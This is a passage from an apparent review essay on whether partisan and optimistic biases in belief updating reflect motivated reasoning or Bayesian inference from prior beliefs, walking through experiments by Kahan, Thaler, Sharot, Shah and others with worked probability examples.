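That argument works only if the change is irrelevant. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that in both designs the change is often relevant. A random treatment can reveal the effect of a motive only if it affects people's reasoning solely through that motive. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but it can't stop a treatment from changing two things. Telling a supporter of the death penalty that a study found no deterrent effect makes the study both unwelcome and surprising. As the example of the unreliable source showed, a surprising report gives even an indifferent reader some reason to doubt whoever made it.

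Party endorsements raise the same problem. Suppose a voter can't tell from a short description whether she would approve of a welfare proposal if she understood it fully, so she puts the chance at 50%. In her experience, her own party backs 60% of the proposals she would approve of and 20% of those she wouldn't, while the other party backs 20% and 60%, respectively. Her party's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her estimate to 75%, and the other party's has a ratio of 1/3 and lowers it to 25%. She treats the same proposal very differently depending on the label because she is using the label as evidence of whether she would approve of it.

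If the description alone takes her to 90%, one endorsement leaves her at 96% and the other at 75%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 21. Researchers could look for this narrowing by varying how much people know about a policy.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, the draft of a 2019 review, give three possible explanations for why people prefer a climate policy with their own party's name on it. They may have inferred what the policy contains, like the voter above. They may have changed their opinion to protect their identity as party members. Or their opinion may not have changed, and they may be using the question to cheer for their side. Only the second is motivated reasoning, but all three could produce the same answers.

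Druckman and McGrath also complain that researchers sometimes assume everyone should trust the sources that researchers trust. An American who distrusts climate scientists and one who dislikes their conclusion will both reject their report. Having the scientists say something the person wants to hear may not separate the two. Someone who distrusts the scientists should distrust that as well, but a source can gain credibility by saying something that goes against its apparent interests. For example, a conservative who starts to trust a liberal newspaper when it criticises a Democrat may be reasoning well.

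Toby Bolsen and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that varied people's goals directly. They gave people facts about a 2007 American energy law, along with an endorsement from Democrats, one from Republicans or none. They asked some people to justify their view of the law, which creates an accuracy goal, and others to justify their party loyalty. Endorsements had no effect on people who had to justify their view of the law. The rest supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did.

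This result favours a hot explanation, because people trying to be accurate should also use endorsements if endorsements are good evidence. But people who have to justify an opinion also have a reason to study the facts, and studying the facts leaves them with less need of an endorsement. Druckman and McGrath add that asking people to justify their party loyalty may have encouraged them to express support for their party rather than say what they believed.

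Ditto and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They describe a catch-22 in all research of this kind. To give people a reason to want a conclusion, an experimenter has to tell them something, and that information may change their judgment for other reasons.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has defended the hot explanation by suggesting that motivated reasoning produced partisans' prior beliefs. That may be true, but the philosopher Daniel Williams points out in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023) that people bring those beliefs with them to the experiment, so the experiment can't show where they came from.

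### Does skill make partisans more biased?

In Kahan's experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test, the people who scored highest on the test disagreed most about its validity. This second result attracted more attention than the first. In 2017, he and his colleagues reported something similar for skill with numbers. People who could correctly interpret figures about a skin cream did worse when identical figures conflicted with their views on gun control.

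Kahan concludes that people use their reasoning ability to defend the position of the group they identify with, and that people with more ability defend it better. If partisan bias came only from careless thinking, the most capable people should be the least biased.

A cold explanation is possible, though, if skilled people check some answers and not others. Consider these invented figures:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
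|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned carrying handguns | 200 | 100 |
| Cities that did not | 90 | 30 |

Crime fell in two thirds of the cities with the ban and in three quarters of those without it. But the ban looks like a success at a glance, because those proportions amount to 200 cities with the ban and only 90 without. A numerate supporter of gun control may glance at the table, see what she expected and move on. The same first impression surprises a numerate opponent, who works out the proportions and gets the right answer. People who can't work out the proportions say the ban worked, whatever they think about guns. So only the numerate people end up disagreeing, just as Kahan would predict, but the disagreement arises simply because people check results that surprise them.

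Williams mentions a related effect in people with no stake in the conclusion. They find it harder to judge whether an argument is valid when it has a conclusion they don't believe, such as "mice are insects".

Kahan distinguishes confirmation bias from politically motivated reasoning to address explanations like these. He defines confirmation bias as letting a prior belief in a claim determine how much weight to give new evidence about it, and politically motivated reasoning as letting political outlook determine that weight. In the second case, a person's outlook also shaped their prior belief, so an observer may think the belief determines the weight when the outlook causes both. In the terms used here, confirmation bias is cold and politically motivated reasoning is hot.

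The distinction can be tested on issues so new that people have no real prior beliefs about them. Confirmation bias should have no effect there, but opposing partisans who want to agree with their groups should still read the evidence differently. This is a better test than repeating the death-penalty study, but hardly any issue is new in every respect. Someone who has never heard of a technology may have firm opinions about the companies that make it and the agencies that would regulate it.

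Kahan also requires an accurate reasoner to decide the weight of evidence without consulting their prior belief in the claim. This requirement is easy to misapply because most of these experiments measure how people rate a study, not how much weight they give it. In the unreliable source example, the believer and the disbeliever gave the report the same weight but formed very different opinions of the source.

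Kunda's study of caffeine illustrates how far ratings and beliefs can diverge. According to *Bayesian or biased?*, the women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research but also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease. Someone who looked only at their criticisms would think they had dismissed the warning.

### Tests that allow for prior beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, who wrote that paper, therefore measured beliefs. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans judged how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. Half of the statements would reflect well on Democrats if true, and half on Republicans. After each judgment, the screen displayed TRUE or FALSE, and people knew that this signal was right two times in three. They later judged every statement again.

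The signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so under Bayes' rule someone who thought a statement 60% likely to be true should move to 75% after TRUE and 43% after FALSE. If Kahan is right, analytic thinkers will depart from these figures in a more partisan way than other people. The researchers found little evidence that they did, and consistent evidence that analytic thinkers ended up closer to Bayes' rule.

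But the single word TRUE gives a clever partisan no methods to criticise, and the reliability of the signal is not in doubt. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that skilled thinkers are more partisan in general than against the idea that they are better at finding fault with unwelcome arguments.

*Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) used arguments from real debates. Each participant rated six arguments, three supporting the view that humans are warming the planet and three opposing it. Some participants had to memorise a pattern of dots, keep it in mind while they read, and answer within 28 seconds. Others could take as long as they liked. The researchers also asked everyone how serious a risk climate change is and whether human activity causes it.

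Researchers can use these questions to separate belief from party, because the two overlap only partly. In one survey that Bago and colleagues cite, 53% of conservative Republicans thought that human activity contributes at least somewhat to global warming. Time to think made people's ratings fit more closely with their prior beliefs, but it didn't increase the effect of party once the researchers had controlled for those beliefs. On Kahan's account, thinking should have widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans who held the same beliefs about the climate.

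This is good evidence against the claim that deliberation serves party loyalty, at least on this issue. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because party loyalty could affect people's first reactions as much as their considered ones, in which case extra thinking would make no difference. Controlling for prior beliefs may also remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Druckman and McGrath distinguish a wish to keep a particular belief from a wish to stay in good standing with a group. A sceptic who hates being wrong about the climate has the first kind of wish, but in this analysis it would look like a strong prior. Little's result explains why it is hard to separate the two.

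McKenna and Dunning (2024) also revisited the gun-control numbers, running three studies with 2,799 people to test whether those with more statistical skill use it selectively. In the first two, they again found the basic bias, with people drawing the right conclusion more often when the data suited their politics. But they favoured a different explanation from Kahan's.

Emotion may matter more than skill. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Jin Woo Kim, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which evidence persuaded partisans whether or not it suited them, as long as nothing had stirred up their feelings. A hot theorist would say that hostility makes people want to resist. A cold theorist could cite Druckman and McGrath, who note that people should read a message differently when it is aimed at their opponents. If a speaker seems to want the opposite of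 what I want, it can be sensible to do the opposite of what they recommend.

### Ratings from people who don't know the result

*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four experiments with 4,010 people, who rated studies either with or without knowing the results. The ratings from people who didn't know the results served as the benchmark. Among those who did, preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings, even when the analysis controlled for the other.

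The benchmark shows whether people mark a study down for an unwelcome result or up for a welcome one. Suppose people who don't know the result give a study 6 out of 10, while supporters of the policy give it 6.2 when the result is welcome and 4.8 when it isn't. These supporters are mostly marking it down. An ordinary outcome-switching experiment would show only the 1.4-point gap. But the blind rating may not be correct for people who know the result, because a surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong.

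The separate effect of preferences is therefore more important, since surprise alone can't explain it, but measurement error might. Suppose that only expectations matter, and that people rate how effective they think a policy is from 0 to 100. Supporters average 70 and opponents 40, and a fifth of the variation within each group is noise. If a supporter and an opponent both answer 55, the supporter has probably answered a little low and the opponent a little high, so the best estimates of their real beliefs are 58 and 52. Researchers who treat those beliefs as equal will attribute the effect of the difference to the supporter's preference.

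Asking several questions about the belief would reduce this problem. It would also help to study people whose support for a policy doesn't depend on whether it works, such as those who favour the death penalty because they think murderers deserve it. In the last study of his dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, Celniker (2022) measured feelings about the parties instead of support for a policy. Feelings are closer to a wish, although people may also dislike a party because of what they believe about it.

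### A message that should teach nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Michael Thaler gives people a message that a Bayesian would find equally believable whichever conclusion it supported, so he doesn't need to measure and subtract their prior beliefs.

One of his questions was about crime. Participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and gave their median guess for 2016, with a reward for accuracy. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was to have come from True News.

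Suppose a Republican guesses 50 and reads "greater". True News would send that message if the real figure is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the real figure is below 50. She has just said that each is 50% likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing about the source. The same is true if she reads "less".

Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 and analysed the answers of about 900 people who preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that didn't (standard error 0.6). The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than messages that suited their party but more than those that didn't.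 A replication a year later with new participants confirmed the results.

People even trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics. When someone's guess is too high, the Fake News message says the answer is even higher. If party loyalty pushed the guess up, they would also like to believe that message.

The effect is modest. Moving someone from 50% to 54.5% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, far weaker than the TRUE and FALSE signals in Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's study. If a person thinks there is a probability q that the truth lies above the guess they wrote down, they should trust "greater" with probability q and "less" with probability 1 − q. A gap of nine points therefore needs a q of only 54.5%, so a guess that was slightly off could produce it.

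However, these slips could explain the results only if Republicans guessed a little lower on crime than they really believe and Democrats a little higher, with both sides understating their party's case on topic after topic. Thaler checked whether the results came from people with lopsided beliefs misreporting their median, and found that they didn't.

Hasty guessing might still produce errors that look like motivated reasoning. A Republican may write down a number after a few seconds' thought and remember news stories about rising crime only on reading the word "greater" in the message. If Republicans have heard more such stories than Democrats have, they will recall more support for the message, whatever they want to be true. Asking people to list reasons on both sides before they guess would test this explanation. If it is right, the gap between the parties should shrink.

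Some people may also have given ratings that favoured their political side instead of ratings they believed. Thaler paid for accuracy, but someone who thinks the chance is 5 in 10 and answers 6 in 10 loses only one point out of 100 on average. As evidence against this explanation, people who had the chance to revise their guesses about the facts tended to move them further from the average guess, although the messages had given them no information.

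These cold explanations are less natural than the priors objection was for the older designs, because they have to assume that people misjudged their own beliefs in a consistent direction. A hot explanation needs only the desire that Thaler set out to find.

### Partisans as press secretaries

Williams doubts that better experiments will settle the dispute, because an imaginative critic can usually think of a belief that would explain the result. He proposes judging the two sides as scientists judge other theories, by how simply they explain a wide range of findings. Kunda made a similar argument from simplicity, but Williams adds an account of what partisans want and why.

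Williams thinks that people treat a political party as an alliance whose success is partly their own. They therefore want to make its case to others, as a press secretary does, and this affects how they think without their noticing. A good press secretary rarely invents facts, because ignoring the evidence makes an advocate unpersuasive. Williams can therefore accept that partisans change their minds when the evidence against them is clear, a finding that critics often treat as evidence against motivated reasoning.

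An advocate can also want to believe something unpleasant. Someone who wants to discredit the government has a reason to exaggerate the danger from crime, even if they hope the country is safe. Rigoli's model makes the same distinction between wanting to believe a claim and wanting it to be true.

Much of Williams's evidence concerns people who accept the same facts and interpret them differently. During the Iraq war, for example, Democrats and Republicans in one study came to agree on the number of American casualties, but disagreed about whether it was high. When the economy is plainly in trouble, partisans agree that it is but disagree about who is to blame. Williams thinks partisans are doing what advocates do when they can't deny an awkward fact.

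People with different priors also do this. An observer who trusts a friend has good reason to think that she was making change when she took money from the tip jar, and a voter who trusts the government has similar reason to blame a recession on something else. No fixed number of casualties counts as "high", and someone who thinks a war is achieving a great deal may compare its casualties with those of larger wars.

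Williams replies that cold theories don't explain why partisans' errors so consistently flatter their own party. If the explanation is biased media, he asks, why would people who want the truth trust such obviously biased sources? *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) answers that people infer that those who share their politics are more likely to be right. The earlier example of two sources showed how such trust can carry over from one subject to another without any mistake. It is less certain that this trust can survive years of obvious slant, so Williams has a reasonable point there.

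He also reports that people adjust their beliefs about climate change according to whether the facts are presented in a way that suits their party's policies. This may not require a desire. It looks like wishful thinking because the merits of a solution don't affect whether the problem exists, but they may affect whether to trust the person describing the problem. A free-market conservative who reads a report calling for more regulation may suspect that its authors decided on the regulation first and then looked for a problem to justify it.

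Williams's theory is also flexible. An advocate should want to know what opponents are saying so as to answer it, yet partisans sometimes avoid such information. He admits that this fits the theory awkwardly, and suggests that partisans may be signalling loyalty or avoiding an unpleasant feeling. If he can add a motive whenever a result doesn't fit, he can't object strongly when critics add a belief.

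The priors objection doesn't apply to one part of Williams's case. He cites experiments in which people who had to argue for a randomly chosen position came to believe it more, although they had no other stake in it. Chance decided which side they were on, so different priors can't explain the difference between the groups. These experiments show that advocacy can bias belief, but not that ordinary party supporters are advocates. Williams most needs to show the latter, but Little and Nunnari's order experiment found an effect when they assigned people a side to argue and none when they merely told people which party supported a proposal.

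On Thaler's crime question, Republicans put more trust in messages saying that the murder rate was higher than they had guessed, even though nobody had asked them to argue for anything. A rise in the murder rate is bad news for Republicans and Democrats alike, so people who simply wanted good news would have put more trust in messages saying that the rate was lower.

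## Belief-updating tasks with a numerical benchmark

Thaler controlled for prior beliefs by sending people a message that gave them no reason to change those beliefs. Other researchers give people information that should change their beliefs, and calculate how large the change should be. If people update by about the right amount after good news but too little after bad news, a difference in prior beliefs is a poor explanation, because the calculation starts from those beliefs.

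### The life-events task

The best-known task of this kind comes from a 2011 paper by Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes the procedure. People estimate their own risk of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as illnesses and crimes. After each estimate, they learn how common the event is in their population. Later they estimate their own risk again.

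Learning that 30% of the population will be robbed is good news for someone who put their own risk at 40%, and bad news for someone who put it at 20%. Both estimates were ten points from the population rate, so researchers compare how far each person moves toward it. Sharot and her colleagues found that people moved further, on average, after good news.

The hot explanation is that people want a safe future and hold unwelcome figures to a higher standard. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" about welcome figures and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones.

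### Equal errors, unequal updates

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the pattern is a statistical artifact. They had published an earlier version of this criticism in *Autism, optimism and positive events* (Harris, Shah and colleagues, 2013). A person's own risk is not the same as the population's. A careful driver who learns that accidents are more common than she thought should raise her estimate of her own risk but still think it lower than other people's. How much she should raise it depends on how different from them she thinks she is.

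Suppose someone believes that an illness affects 20% of people but puts their own risk at 10%, because they have healthy habits. The odds are 1 to 4 for people in general and 1 to 9 for this person. What they know about themselves has therefore multiplied the odds by (1/9)/(1/4), or 4/9, which is the likelihood ratio of their personal evidence. If they learn that the true rate is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, their own odds should become:

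3/7 × 4/9 = 4/21

That is a probability of 16%, so their estimate should rise by 6 points. The table shows the same calculation for a true rate of 10%, and for someone who puts their own risk at 30% because the illness runs in the family.

| Own risk at first | After learning that the rate is 30% | After learning that the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% (up 6.0) | 4.7% (down 5.3) |
| 30% | 42.4% (up 12.4) | 16.0% (down 14.0) |

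Everyone in the table was ten points wrong about the illness, but Bayes' rule requires four different updates. A raw difference between updates after good and bad news therefore does not prove bias.

The person with healthy habits should move slightly further after bad news, which would look like pessimism. But in an ordinary experiment each event has one true rate, and people's guesses fall on either side of it. Suppose the true rate is 30% and two people have the same healthy habits. One guesses 20% and puts their own risk at 10%. The other guesses 40% and puts their own risk at 22.9%. Once they learn the true rate, both should put their own risk at 16%. The first person got bad news and moved 6.0 points, while the second got good news and moved 6.9, so together they look optimistic. Shah and colleagues simulated 52 unbiased Bayesians, nearly all of whom thought themselves less at risk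 than average, and found the same false optimism. If people think themselves more at risk than average, the result reverses.

Researchers using the task can also mistake good news for bad. Garrett and Sharot give the example of someone who puts their own risk of robbery at 10% and other people's at 40%, then learns that the rate is 30%. If researchers ask only about the person's own risk, they will count this as bad news, because 30 is more than 10. But the person has learned that robbery is less common than they thought, and by Bayes' rule they should lower their estimate of their own risk to 6.7%. Someone who reasoned perfectly would be recorded as becoming more hopeful after bad news. This happens to people who think they are safer than others, so it makes people in general look more resistant to bad news than they are.

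Researchers can test for the artifact by asking about pleasant events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains that if people look optimistic only because the unpleasant events are rare, they should look pessimistic about pleasant events that are equally rare. Someone who wants a happy future should instead more readily accept that a pleasant event is likely. Shah and colleagues reported the pessimistic pattern and found no evidence of optimistic updating in any of their five experiments.

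### Garrett and Sharot's defence

Garrett and Sharot replied to each of these points in 2017. They said that earlier studies had already asked people to estimate the population's risk as well as their own. When researchers used the population estimates to decide what counted as good news, people still changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. One of those studies was their own *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), which reported that people also updated their beliefs about the population asymmetrically. Participants' priors could explain that asymmetry, but not the one in their beliefs about themselves.

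Garrett and Sharot also objected to the simulated Bayesians, whose likelihood ratios averaged 0.70. Among 32 real participants the average was 1.12, which did not differ reliably from 1. Someone with a ratio of 1 thinks they are at average risk, so they should revise their estimate up or down by the full size of their error. The artifact then disappears.

But an average ratio can be misleading. A person who thinks they have half the average odds of one misfortune and twice the average odds of another has ratios of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 even though the two cancel out. In Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's data, the average ratio was about 1.55, yet 56% of the ratios were below 1. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that people can rate themselves safer than others on average and still have an average ratio above 1.

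Comparing each update with its own benchmark avoids this problem. Garrett and Sharot did this for the same 32 people, using Shah and colleagues' formulas, and found that participants departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good.

They replied that Shah and colleagues had used poor materials for pleasant events. Nobody keeps statistics on how many people eat at their favourite restaurant or receive a present, so the researchers had to make up the figures. And since most people expect to receive a present at some point in their lives, their estimates can hardly go any higher.

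Another problem was that most of the events were rare. Suppose an event has a true rate of 30%, and people guess at random between 0 and 100. Those who guess too high are wrong by 35 points on average, and those who guess too low by 15. If everyone then moves halfway to the truth, those who guessed too high move 17.5 points on average, and those who guessed too low move 7.5. This looks like optimism if the event is unpleasant and pessimism if it is pleasant.

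Garrett and Sharot ran 1,000 simulations of people who guessed event rates at random and then moved their guesses a random part of the way to the true rate. With Shah and colleagues' event rates, a false bias appeared every time, and its direction reversed between unpleasant and pleasant events. With rates centred on the middle of the scale, it appeared about 5% of the time, as expected by chance.

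These simulations support Shah and colleagues' general claim that people with no bias can look optimistic, but cast doubt on whether this happened in the original task. That task used events with rates between 10% and 70% and accepted answers between 3% and 77%. Both ranges are centred on 40%, so people had equal room to be wrong in each direction. But centring the rates doesn't solve the other problem. If the true rate is 40%, and our two people with healthy habits guess 30% and 50%, the first should move 6.9 points after the bad news and the second 7.9 points after the good news.

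To test pleasant events more fairly, Garrett and Sharot collected real statistics on everyday events. They asked Americans in their twenties whether each of 100 things, such as hearing a new song they liked or arguing with a relative, had happened to them in the past four weeks. They used the answers of 227 people as the true rates, then asked a new group to estimate how likely 54 of the events were in the coming month. They report optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

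*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, from another group, reports less clear results. Healthy people changed their estimates of how likely unpleasant events were by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad news. For pleasant events, they changed their estimates by 7.8 points after either kind of news. If the bias came from wanting a happy future, it should have appeared for both kinds of event.

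### Comparing people with simulated Bayesians

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux redesigned the task to remove several of these problems. Their 27 participants estimated the population's risk and their own, saw the supposed true rate, and immediately estimated their own risk again. All the earlier figures stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

The researchers had secretly invented the rates by taking each person's guess about the population and adding or subtracting an average of about 14 points. Chance determined which events brought good news, so people's knowledge of particular events couldn't have given them systematically better grounds for rejecting the bad news.

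| Average, in percentage points | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the guess about the population | 13.45 | 13.86 |
| Update that Bayes' rule requires | 11.04 | 11.97 |
| Actual update | 7.53 | 6.45 |

People should have moved further after bad news than after good news, but they moved less far. They covered 68% of the required distance after good news and 54% after bad. The required distance was larger for bad news because the researchers built each rate around the person's own guess. This put people who thought themselves safer than average in the position of the person in the first row of the earlier table, who should move further up than down. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux therefore found optimism even though the artifact in this design worked against finding it.

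They also fitted mathematical models to the answers. A Bayesian model with an extra parameter for optimism fitted better than one without it, but a simpler model fitted better still. In the simpler model, people change their estimate by some fraction of its error. That fraction is larger for good news than for bad, and smaller when people think they are unlike the average person. So people may not be using anything like Bayes' rule in this task, even though the rule shows how far they ought to move.

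People updated their beliefs too little after both good and bad news, which researchers call conservatism. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also found widespread conservatism when it compared people's updates with a Bayesian standard. Conservatism doesn't require a desire, since someone who doesn't quite trust a statistic, or doesn't see how it applies to them, will update too little on either kind of news.

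Distrust could also explain some of the difference between good and bad news. The invented rates averaged 34% when the news was good and 59% when it was bad. Someone who reads that more than half of people like them will suffer some misfortune may reasonably suspect a mistake, but the benchmark assumes that they fully believe the figure. The researchers capped the rates at 90% because higher ones would not have been believable, and they excluded one participant who realised that the figures were invented. They could have tested for distrust by asking people how much they trusted each figure. If people who trusted the good and bad figures equally still changed their estimates less after the bad ones, distrust would not be the reason.

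### Events that nobody cares about

If the asymmetry comes from a wish, it should disappear when people don't care whether the event happens. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total, and found asymmetric updating for neutral events. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret. They concluded that the standard research on optimistic updating has serious flaws. Punit Shah, one of the team, told Medical Xpress (2021) that there is evidence that people are optimistic "in certain situations", but not that they are generally optimistic.

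Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disputed Burton and colleagues' data and design. The events had an average rate of about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, so people had more room to guess too high than too low. Each person also had only about seven neutral events in each direction. The main analysis allowed for differences between people in how much they updated, but not in how lopsided their updating was, which produces too many false positives.

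Garrett and Sharot then reanalysed the data, including a fourth experiment with 200 people that Burton and colleagues had left out of their pooled results. Only one of four other methods of analysis now showed a significant asymmetry. The remaining three gave p-values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Garrett and Sharot correctly count these as failures to find the effect, but results this close to the threshold are poor evidence that there is no effect.

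Their new experiment is more useful. One hundred people estimated how likely they were to do or experience 39 things, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The rates ran from 10% to 70% and the answers from 3% to 77%, as in the original task. Each person rated about 19 of the events as neutral. For these events, people changed their estimates about as much after learning that an event was less likely than they thought as after learning it was more likely (p = 0.74).

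Garrett and Sharot overstate their results when they say they found no bias whichever analysis they used. Two of their analyses showed no difference, and three showed a significant one. By their account, two of those three went against Burton and colleagues' finding and one agreed with it. Their data therefore support Burton and colleagues' complaint that the result depends on the method. Unlike Burton and colleagues, they did not preregister their study, which leaves more room to choose between methods after seeing the results.

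The new experiment makes it less likely that uneven room on the scale produced the original result. It does less to address the problem with personal risk, because people often think they are less likely than others to be robbed, but few think this about buying detergent. A Bayesian whose likelihood ratios for buying detergent were near 1 would update symmetrically about it and still look biased about robbery. A better control would use neutral events that people think are much less likely to happen to them than to others, such as buying cat food when they have no cat.

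FORRT's *Optimism where there is none*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, Garrett and Sharot's experiment, and records it as failed. Burton and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Learning where one ranks

Much of this argument is about what people think makes them different from the average. Economists avoid the issue by giving people evidence whose strength everyone knows. In a typical experiment, people take a test, estimate their chance of being in the top half, and then receive hints that are right a known percentage of the time.

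Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, ran a version with 297 students in Denmark. The students did puzzles that supposedly measured intelligence, verbal ability or mathematical ability, and the computer compared each of them with seven others. It then drew a ball from a virtual urn, which held seven black balls and three red ones if the student was in the top half, and three black and seven red otherwise. The students saw the ball but not the urn, and again gave the probability that they were in the top half. They did this six times for each test, and the payment rules rewarded them for stating their true beliefs.

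A black ball has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 for being in the top half, and a red ball has a ratio of 3/7. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate of being in the top half should move to 70% after a black ball and 30% after a red one. One ball of each colour should leave their estimate unchanged.

Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, in *Managing Self-Confidence*, had earlier found that 656 students who received hints about their rank on an IQ test gave more weight to positive hints than to negative ones. David Eil and Justin Rao also reported in 2011 that people gave more weight to good news. But Buser and colleagues list several later studies that did not find this bias, among them one by Alexander Coutts and one by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele. If anything, people in those two studies gave more weight to bad news. Seda Ertac found the same tendency with a different kind of hint.

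These studies differed in how likely the good outcome was and in whether people stood to gain money or self-esteem. The kind of stake might matter, because people may want to think well of themselves more than they want to expect a small prize. Barron's *Belief updating* (2020) examined whether the asymmetry extends to purely financial matters, and Buser and colleagues, who cite an earlier version, count it among the studies that found no asymmetry. But the kind of stake can't be the whole explanation, since self-esteem was at stake in some of the other studies that found no bias.

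Buser and colleagues' results are mixed. About one update in ten went in the wrong direction, and this was roughly twice as common after bad news, which they take as a sign of self-serving motives. But about a quarter of the time people didn't update at all, and this was more common after good news. A student who wanted to believe they were clever should have ignored bad news more often than good news.

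Students also reported how important each skill was for success in their field. When they considered a skill more important, they began with more confidence and then revised their beliefs less, both upward and downward, but their updating was no more lopsided. The extra initial confidence might come from a wish or from experience, though each session contained students from only one faculty, so a mathematics student had little reason to expect to outrank the others at mathematics.

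As with Thaler's test, symmetric updating rules out only a wish that affects how people treat each hint. A wish could still have raised their opinion of themselves beforehand. The students' first estimates of their chance of being in the top half averaged 54%, though only half of them could be there.

A positive result has a cold explanation too. Most people who think they are in the top half will find a black ball both welcome and expected. If they give more weight to evidence that agrees with what they already believe, they will seem to favor good news. Researchers could check this with people who think they are probably in the bottom half. For them a black ball is welcome but unexpected, so a bias toward good news should lead them to give it more weight, and a bias toward their existing belief should lead them to give it less.

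### The factory game

An experiment can avoid this overlap between what people want and what they expect by assigning the preference at random. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) came close to this in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*. In their game, 84 participants watched televisions and telephones move along a conveyor belt and decided whether they were in a factory that mostly made televisions or one that mostly made telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they gained points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one.

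The researchers also told each person that they had invested in one type of factory. People gained points whenever they were in that type and lost points whenever they were in the other. They couldn't control which type they were in, and their answers didn't affect these points. So they had a reason to hope they were in one type, but no reason to say so unless they believed it. The researchers asked questions beforehand to check that people understood this.

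People said 53.7% of the time that they were in the factory they hoped for, more often than they really were. They mistook an unwelcome factory for a welcome one 31% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. They also watched fewer items before reaching the welcome conclusion, and needed a smaller share of the items to support it. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same results.

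Unlike the patients in Ditto and Lopez's saliva experiment, who probably expected to be healthy, these people had no obvious reason to expect one factory over the other. The error-cost account also does little to explain the result, because the researchers attached the same kind of reward and penalty to both answers. The result is hard to explain with Rigoli's model too, because in that model merely wanting something to be true has no effect on belief. Rigoli would have to say that people benefited from believing they were in the factory they wanted, perhaps through a few seconds of pleasure.

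### A head start or a heavier weight

Gesiarz and colleagues then used a drift-diffusion model to investigate how the bias arose. In this model, a person's opinion is like a marker between two lines, one for each answer. Every item on the belt pushes the marker toward one line or the other, with some random variation, and the person answers when the marker reaches a line. The starting point is where the marker is before any items appear, and the drift rate is how fast the evidence moves it.

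Suppose a person hopes for televisions and normally answers once they have seen six more of one item than of the other. A shifted starting point would be like beginning the game one television ahead. The person would then say "television factory" after a lead of only five televisions, but would need a lead of seven telephones to say "telephone factory". The advantage would stay at one item however long they watched, so enough evidence would outweigh it.

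With a biased drift rate, the bias could instead grow the longer the person watches. If each television counted for 10% more than each telephone, the televisions would be one item ahead after ten of each, and ten items ahead after a hundred of each.

The best-fitting model included biases in both the starting point and the drift rate. The starting point was 0.512, only slightly above the halfway point of 0.5, and 62% of people leaned toward the welcome answer. The drift-rate bias was more common, appearing in 87% of people.

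A shifted starting point represents a prior belief in this model, so by itself it can't distinguish a hot explanation from a cold one. Some people may simply expect things to turn out well. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, more optimistic people overestimated how often an unfamiliar shape would bring a reward, but the bias disappeared as they became less uncertain. A Bayesian with an optimistic prior should behave this way, and the prior could have come from a fortunate life.

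The biased drift rate is better evidence for a hot explanation. A prior belief about the factory cannot make welcome items keep counting for more when everyone sees the same belt. People with a larger shift in their starting point also did not have a significantly larger bias in their drift rate, which we would expect if already leaning toward one factory made people discount items that pointed to the other.

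Gesiarz and colleagues interpret the drift result as people giving more weight to each welcome item, but the model doesn't establish this directly. In the best-fitting model, the drift rate depends on which factory the person is really in, and the adjustment is the same however strong the evidence is. A version in which the adjustment grew with the strength of the evidence fitted less well. People didn't know which factory they were in, so any effect must have come through the items they saw.

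Attention could also produce the bias without a wish. Telling someone that they have invested in televisions makes televisions stand out. They may then ask "Is this the television factory?" and look for a "yes", as people do with hypotheses they don't care about. The experimenters could test this by making people lose points whenever they were in the factory they had invested in. If attention caused the bias, people should still lean toward believing they are in that factory, but if a wish caused it, they should lean toward believing they are in the other one.

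## Psychology experiments given to language models

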